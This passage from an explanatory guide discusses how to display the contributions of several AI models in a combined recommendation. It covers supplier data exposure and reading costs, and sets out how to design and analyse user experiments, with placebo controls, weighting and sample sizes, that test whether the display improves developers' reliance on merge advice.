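A missing model can change the decision as well as the display. If A times out in the loan example and the system rescales the other weights, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the lender approves an applicant it would normally refuse. The officer then needs to see something like "Model A did not respond. This score uses only B and C", not just a small grey "unavailable" beside A's name. The lender may prefer to hold the application until A is back.

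The display also shouldn't show a missing model's contribution as zero, because a model that answered can have a true effect of zero, as B's leave-one-out effect on that loan was. For votes, the display can read "2 of 2 responding models support this; the third timed out". A refusal needs its own label, because it may reflect a supplier's safety rules and have nothing to do with the code.

### Sending one request to several companies

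When the developer's question goes to three suppliers, all three receive the payment code. The builder has to check three sets of terms, and a security failure at any of the suppliers could expose the code. The synthesiser's supplier also receives the other suppliers' answers, which may repeat the code. Each rerun sends everything out again, and the stored records are another copy the builder has to protect.

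The terms can differ within one company. Google uses content from its free tier, but not its paid tier, to improve its products, so a developer who tests a panel on free accounts may give Google more content to use than the finished product would. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% more to keep processing in one region for their newer models.

Perplexity's agent for Mac computers offers one way to reduce the exposure. According to *Claude Fable and Mythos trim the verbiage*, it starts a task with large models in the cloud, uses a small model on the user's own computer for any step that involves private files, and then merges the results. The agent requires a Mac with at least 24 GB of memory. The small model may also be less accurate, so labeling the parts of the result that came from it would help.

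A display that names the models helps users by telling them which companies received their text. To do this fully, it must also list models that timed out or whose answers the synthesiser did not use, because the companies that supply them received the text too.

### What it costs to read

Reading the answers can easily cost more than running the models. A 1,000-token answer is about 750 words and takes roughly three minutes to read. At $60 an hour, if the developer reads all three answers, it takes about nine minutes, or about $9 of their time, to check a result that cost 22¢ to produce. A claim trace that costs 5.6¢ pays for itself if it saves the developer four seconds.

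Researchers have measured some of the costs to readers and not others:

| Cost to the reader | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Time | Measured for film-review labellers |
| Conflicting detail | Measured for forecast charts and contradictory passages |
| Mistaking a large contribution for quality | Indirect, from data scientists who misread feature contributions |
| Mistaking a familiar brand for accuracy | Indirect, from music listeners' ratings of Facebook as a source |

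The labellers' times are weak evidence about developers or loan officers, who have more to read and more reason to read it. The two indirect findings come from studies of features and data sources, and a test with whole models could give different results.

The third cost is a serious concern because a ranking of contributions can change substantially while the models and their answers stay the same. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* lets the evaluator decide which models tend to come first when the calculation adds them one at a time. Models added earlier get more credit because the group has more left to gain. GPT-4 ranked first of the 20 models with no such preference, and it stayed first, with more than five times the value of the runner-up, under a strong preference for models that people had favoured in head-to-head comparisons. When the researchers added an equally strong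 preference for open-source models, GPT-4 fell to fourth, behind the much less capable guanaco-33b.

The researchers say these settings express an evaluator's priorities and don't make open-source models better. A user who sees only the badge "top contributor: guanaco-33b" can't know this and will probably take it as a recommendation.

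## Testing whether the display improves reliance

To find out whether a contribution display helps, a builder can give several groups of people the same advice and change only what appears beside it. Suppose the payment team's system averages three models' estimates of the risk that a code change is unsafe, and advises merging if the average is below 50%. For one change, A puts the risk at 10%, B at 20% and C at 75%. The average is 35%, so the advice is to merge. Each developer sees one of four screens:

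| Group | What appears beside "Risk 35%, safe to merge" |
|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing |
| True contributions | "A lowered the risk by 12.5 points, B lowered it by 7.5, and C raised it by 20." |
| Agreement with reliability | "Two of three models rated this change safe. When the models split 2–1 in the past, the advice was right 63% of the time." |
| Placebo | "A raised the risk by 9 points, B lowered it by 14, and C raised it by 5." (figures from another change) |

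A computer should assign developers to groups at random, so that the more careful ones don't all choose the same screen. Everyone should get the same instructions and judge the same changes, in random order.

### Why include a placebo

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but tells people nothing useful. The idea comes from an experiment at a library photocopier, in which a researcher with a few pages to copy asked to go ahead of other people. 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher gave a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

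Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebo explanations with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got placebos, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Trust ratings were similar for real and placebo explanations, and mostly higher than with no explanations. The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, a gap of that size would appear about 9% of the time even if explanations had no effect.

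In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger study with 189 people learning the best age to claim an American state pension. People found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones. But in a later test without help, those who had read useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read placebos, a difference that a satisfaction survey alone would have missed.

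Placebos can also lower trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The builder therefore can't predict what a placebo will do, and needs the advice-only group as well.

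The placebo can be either figures borrowed from another change or a sentence such as "All three models contributed to this score." Borrowed figures look just like true contributions, but a developer who acts on them may make a mistake. True contributions could then do better than the placebo without helping anyone, so the builder should compare both with advice alone. The sentence avoids that problem and doesn't deceive anyone, but it looks much less impressive than a set of numbers. Borrowed figures are the better control if they come from a change with a similar score and the same advice.

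### Choosing the cases

The test needs past changes that the team now knows to be safe or unsafe. It also needs enough of the cases in which a display could matter most, including unanimous errors and correct dissent, where one model was right and the advice was wrong. Suppose normal work looks like this:

| Type of case | Per 100 changes in normal work | In a test of 40 changes |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 50 | 10 |
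| Advice right, one model wrong | 20 | 10 |
| All three models wrong | 18 | 10 |
| Advice wrong, one model right | 12 | 10 |

An ordinary sample of 40 changes would contain only about five cases of correct dissent, too few to measure how each developer handles them. The balanced test avoids this problem, but its advice is right only half the time, compared with 70% in normal work. The team therefore has to weight each type of case by its normal share when calculating the results.

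The test should also avoid showing people after each change whether the advice was right. That feedback would teach them to distrust a system that usually works, and it would make the reliability figures on the screen look false. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe both affect their trust. All four groups should therefore learn at the start that the advice is normally right 70% of the time. Otherwise the reliability group might do better just because it was the only one with an accuracy figure.

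Developers also need the code and test results they would have at work. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), one type of explanation made people rely on an AI more, but the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important facts about the case. Without those facts, everyone relied on the AI most of the time, whether or not they saw explanations.

### An invented result

Suppose the team weights the results to match 100 normal changes, where the advice is right on 70 and wrong on 30. Developers who see only the advice follow 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. Developers who also see each model's true contribution follow 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. Each decision is yes or no, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

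| | Advice only | True contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 63 | 56 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 18 |
| **Right decisions** | **75** | **74** |
| Right advice rejected | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong advice followed | 18 | 12 |

Overreliance fell by 20 percentage points, but accuracy also fell, from 75% to 74%. Underreliance rose by only 10 points, but this rise applied to 70 changes and added 7 errors, while the fall in overreliance applied to 30 changes and removed 6.

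If the team did not weight the results of the balanced test, it would reach the opposite conclusion, that the display improves accuracy. When the advice is right half the time, the same behaviour gives 65% accuracy without the display and 70% with it.

If the placebo group also followed 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, the true figures added nothing, and any panel of numbers would have made developers more sceptical. If the placebo group behaved like the advice-only group, the content of the true display probably caused the change.

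Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are rarely equally bad. Suppose the system rated all 100 changes safe. Following wrong advice then means merging an unsafe change, and rejecting right advice means delaying a safe one. If an unsafe merge costs $1,000 and a delay costs $100, mistakes cost $18,700 with advice alone and $13,400 with the display, so the display is worth having despite the lower accuracy. But if automatic checks limit the damage from an unsafe merge to $500, and a delay to an urgent fix costs $1,000, mistakes cost $16,000 with advice alone and $20,000 with the display. The display reduces the total cost whenever an unsafe merge costs more than 7/6 as much as a delay.

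The team should assign these costs to the final decisions, not to whether developers follow the advice. When the system wrongly rates a change unsafe, a developer who follows the advice only delays a safe change. The team also needs to agree on the costs before seeing the results, because it could otherwise adjust them to justify almost any display.

### Measures that mislead on their own

Trust questionnaires may show that people like having an explanation without showing which one helps. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose whether people saw charts, rules or sentences, with no significant difference between the three. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that studies aiming to increase trust tend to neglect whether explanations help people spot wrong predictions.

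Trust can move in the opposite direction from reliance. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to predict salaries, first alone and then with a model's help. When people were confident in their own first answers, they reported 5% more trust in the model's prediction but 7.8% less reliance on it. Someone who already knows the answer can trust the model without needing it. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because asking an expert was socially harder.

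The agreement rate, or how often the final answer matches the advice, includes cases where people mostly reached the answer themselves. Papantonis and Belle found that in 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, people rated their own reliance below 3 out of 7. The rate also doesn't show whether the advice was right. In the invented result, it falls from 81% to 68%. If people using another display followed 62 pieces of right advice and only six of wrong advice, the rate would also be 68%, but accuracy would be 86%.

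The switching rate, or how often people who first disagreed with the advice then adopt it, is better evidence of influence. But it counts switches to right and wrong answers the same. Reporting RAIR and RSR separately distinguishes them, though both measures depend on initial disagreements, which may be rare. Papantonis and Belle's four groups switched in 34% to 50% of their initial disagreements, but there were too few disagreements for the tests to detect differences between groups. None of these measures would detect a display that makes people abandon a right answer they had shared with the AI.

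A more detailed measure can still hide harmful behaviour in an average. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran two experiments in which 1,511 people estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date. Everyone saw the same AI predictions. Some people also saw which features mattered to the AI, and some learned the outcome after each case. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

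weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Someone who moves from 40% to 70% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% scores 1.5, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. Someone who moves from 40% to 30% after seeing the same estimate scores −0.5 and has contradicted the AI.

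Learning the outcomes raised the average weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. It reduced errors by only about 0.16 and 0.05, and the smaller reduction wasn't statistically significant. The explanations had no reliable effect on either measure. Errors fell less than the weight of advice rose partly because learning the outcomes made extreme responses more common. Overshooting rose from 8.5% to 21.3% of answers, and contradiction from 3.2% to 6.6%. These partly cancel out in the average, so it can seem reasonable while many individual answers get worse.

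A quiz about the display has limits too. In Papantonis and Belle's study, 64.3% of people who had seen explanations could name the most important feature in a new case, while nobody in the other groups could. Yet the people who had seen explanations were no better at spotting the model's errors. The payment team can use a quiz to check that developers understand the contributions, but the main outcome should be the accuracy or total cost of their decisions. The team can also measure how often developers follow right and wrong advice, to see where a change in that outcome came from, and how long their decisions take.

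### How many people to test

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

people per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for developers' accuracy scores and 25 points for their overreliance scores, which use only the cases with wrong advice.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
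|---|---|
| 20 points of overreliance | 25 |
| 5 points of accuracy | 63 |
| 3 points of accuracy | 175 |
| 1 point of accuracy | 1,570 |

A test with 60 people per group would almost certainly detect the 20-point fall in overreliance but probably miss the one-point fall in accuracy. The researchers could then truthfully report that the display "reduced overreliance with no significant loss of accuracy", and readers would take this as a success.

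A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a display has no effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations helped language models, standing in for human readers, to judge energy forecasts. The researchers decided in advance that a difference of up to about five points was too small to matter. One comparison found no significant effect on accuracy, but the probability that the true effect was small enough to ignore was only about 35%. The placebo also raised the judges' confidence, which is a reason to include one in tests with people but isn't evidence of how people would react.

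The payment team should likewise choose the smallest difference that would matter before it starts the test. If that is three points and the team plans three comparisons between groups, it needs a stricter significance level for each comparison, which raises the sample size to about 233 people per group, or 932 in all. The analysis also has to account for repeated answers from the same person.

Few companies can run a test with 932 developers. A team of 40 could drop the placebo and have everyone use two versions, in random order, on different changes. Comparing each developer's results with the two versions removes much of the variation between developers. Developers who had already seen real contributions might recognise a placebo, so the placebo is better tested on outside participants.

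### Debriefing

The placebo group sees false figures, so its members should work only on old changes, not live code. Eiband and colleagues worry that companies could use placebo explanations to deceive users, and a team that hid the placebo after the test would come close to doing that. The team can state in the consent form that some of the information may be inaccurate. After the last session, it should explain which figures came from other changes and let participants withdraw their answers. It should also tell everyone that the test contained far more wrong advice than normal, or developers may return to work trusting the system too little.

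### Testing over several weeks

A display can raise trust at first without having a lasting effect. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied drivers for ride and delivery platforms using a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some drivers saw only average estimates, while others also saw optimistic and pessimistic figures. Before using the tool, those shown the extra figures trusted it more (4.18 versus 3.34 on a five-point scale). After seven days of use, the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly (3.52 versus 3.59). The researchers asked different questions at the end, so the scores can't be used to measure how much trust fell.

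Dropouts complicate a long test. In the same study, only 33 of the 51 drivers finished. Drivers who saw ranges and more cautious wording reported the lowest daily trust, at 2.77, compared with 3.16 for those who saw averages alone, but their reliance score was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.32. The researchers counted drivers who stopped responding as no longer relying on the tool, and fewer drivers dropped out of the group with cautious wording. In the other groups, drivers who lost trust may have left instead of reporting it, which would have made trust in those groups look higher.

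The payment team should therefore report how many people left each group and measure continued use among everyone originally assigned. It can repeat the test after six weeks by giving developers a few old changes with known outcomes, since mistakes in live code may take months to appear. Records of how often developers open the display would show whether they still use it.

### Keep, change or remove

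Some results should worry the team even if users say they like the display:

- People follow more right advice and more wrong advice, and accuracy stays the same.
- Trust or confidence rises as much with the placebo as with true contributions, with no improvement in decisions.
- People accept more unanimous errors.
- Developers take longer over each change but make equally costly mistakes.
- The benefit disappears when the team repeats the test.

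Before collecting any data, the team can define the display's net benefit as the reduction in the cost of mistakes, compared with advice alone, minus the cost of running and reading the display.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A clear net benefit, better than the placebo, that lasts in the repeat test | Keep the display |
| A net benefit, but no better than the placebo | Change it, because the contributions aren't causing the benefit; try a simple reminder to check the code |
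| Agreement with reliability has a larger net benefit | Replace the contributions with it |
| A net benefit on some types of case and a loss on others | Show the display only for the types where it helps, and test that version |
| Too uncertain to rule out a worthwhile benefit or a serious loss | Test more people before releasing it |
| No worthwhile benefit, or a net loss | Remove the display |

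With the invented result and the costs of $1,000 and $100, the display saves $53 per change. If a developer takes one minute to read it, that time costs $1 at $60 an hour. The team should keep the display if the placebo group did worse and the saving lasts. But the display also leads to one extra mistake per 100 changes and takes time to read, so the team should remove it if every mistake costs the same.
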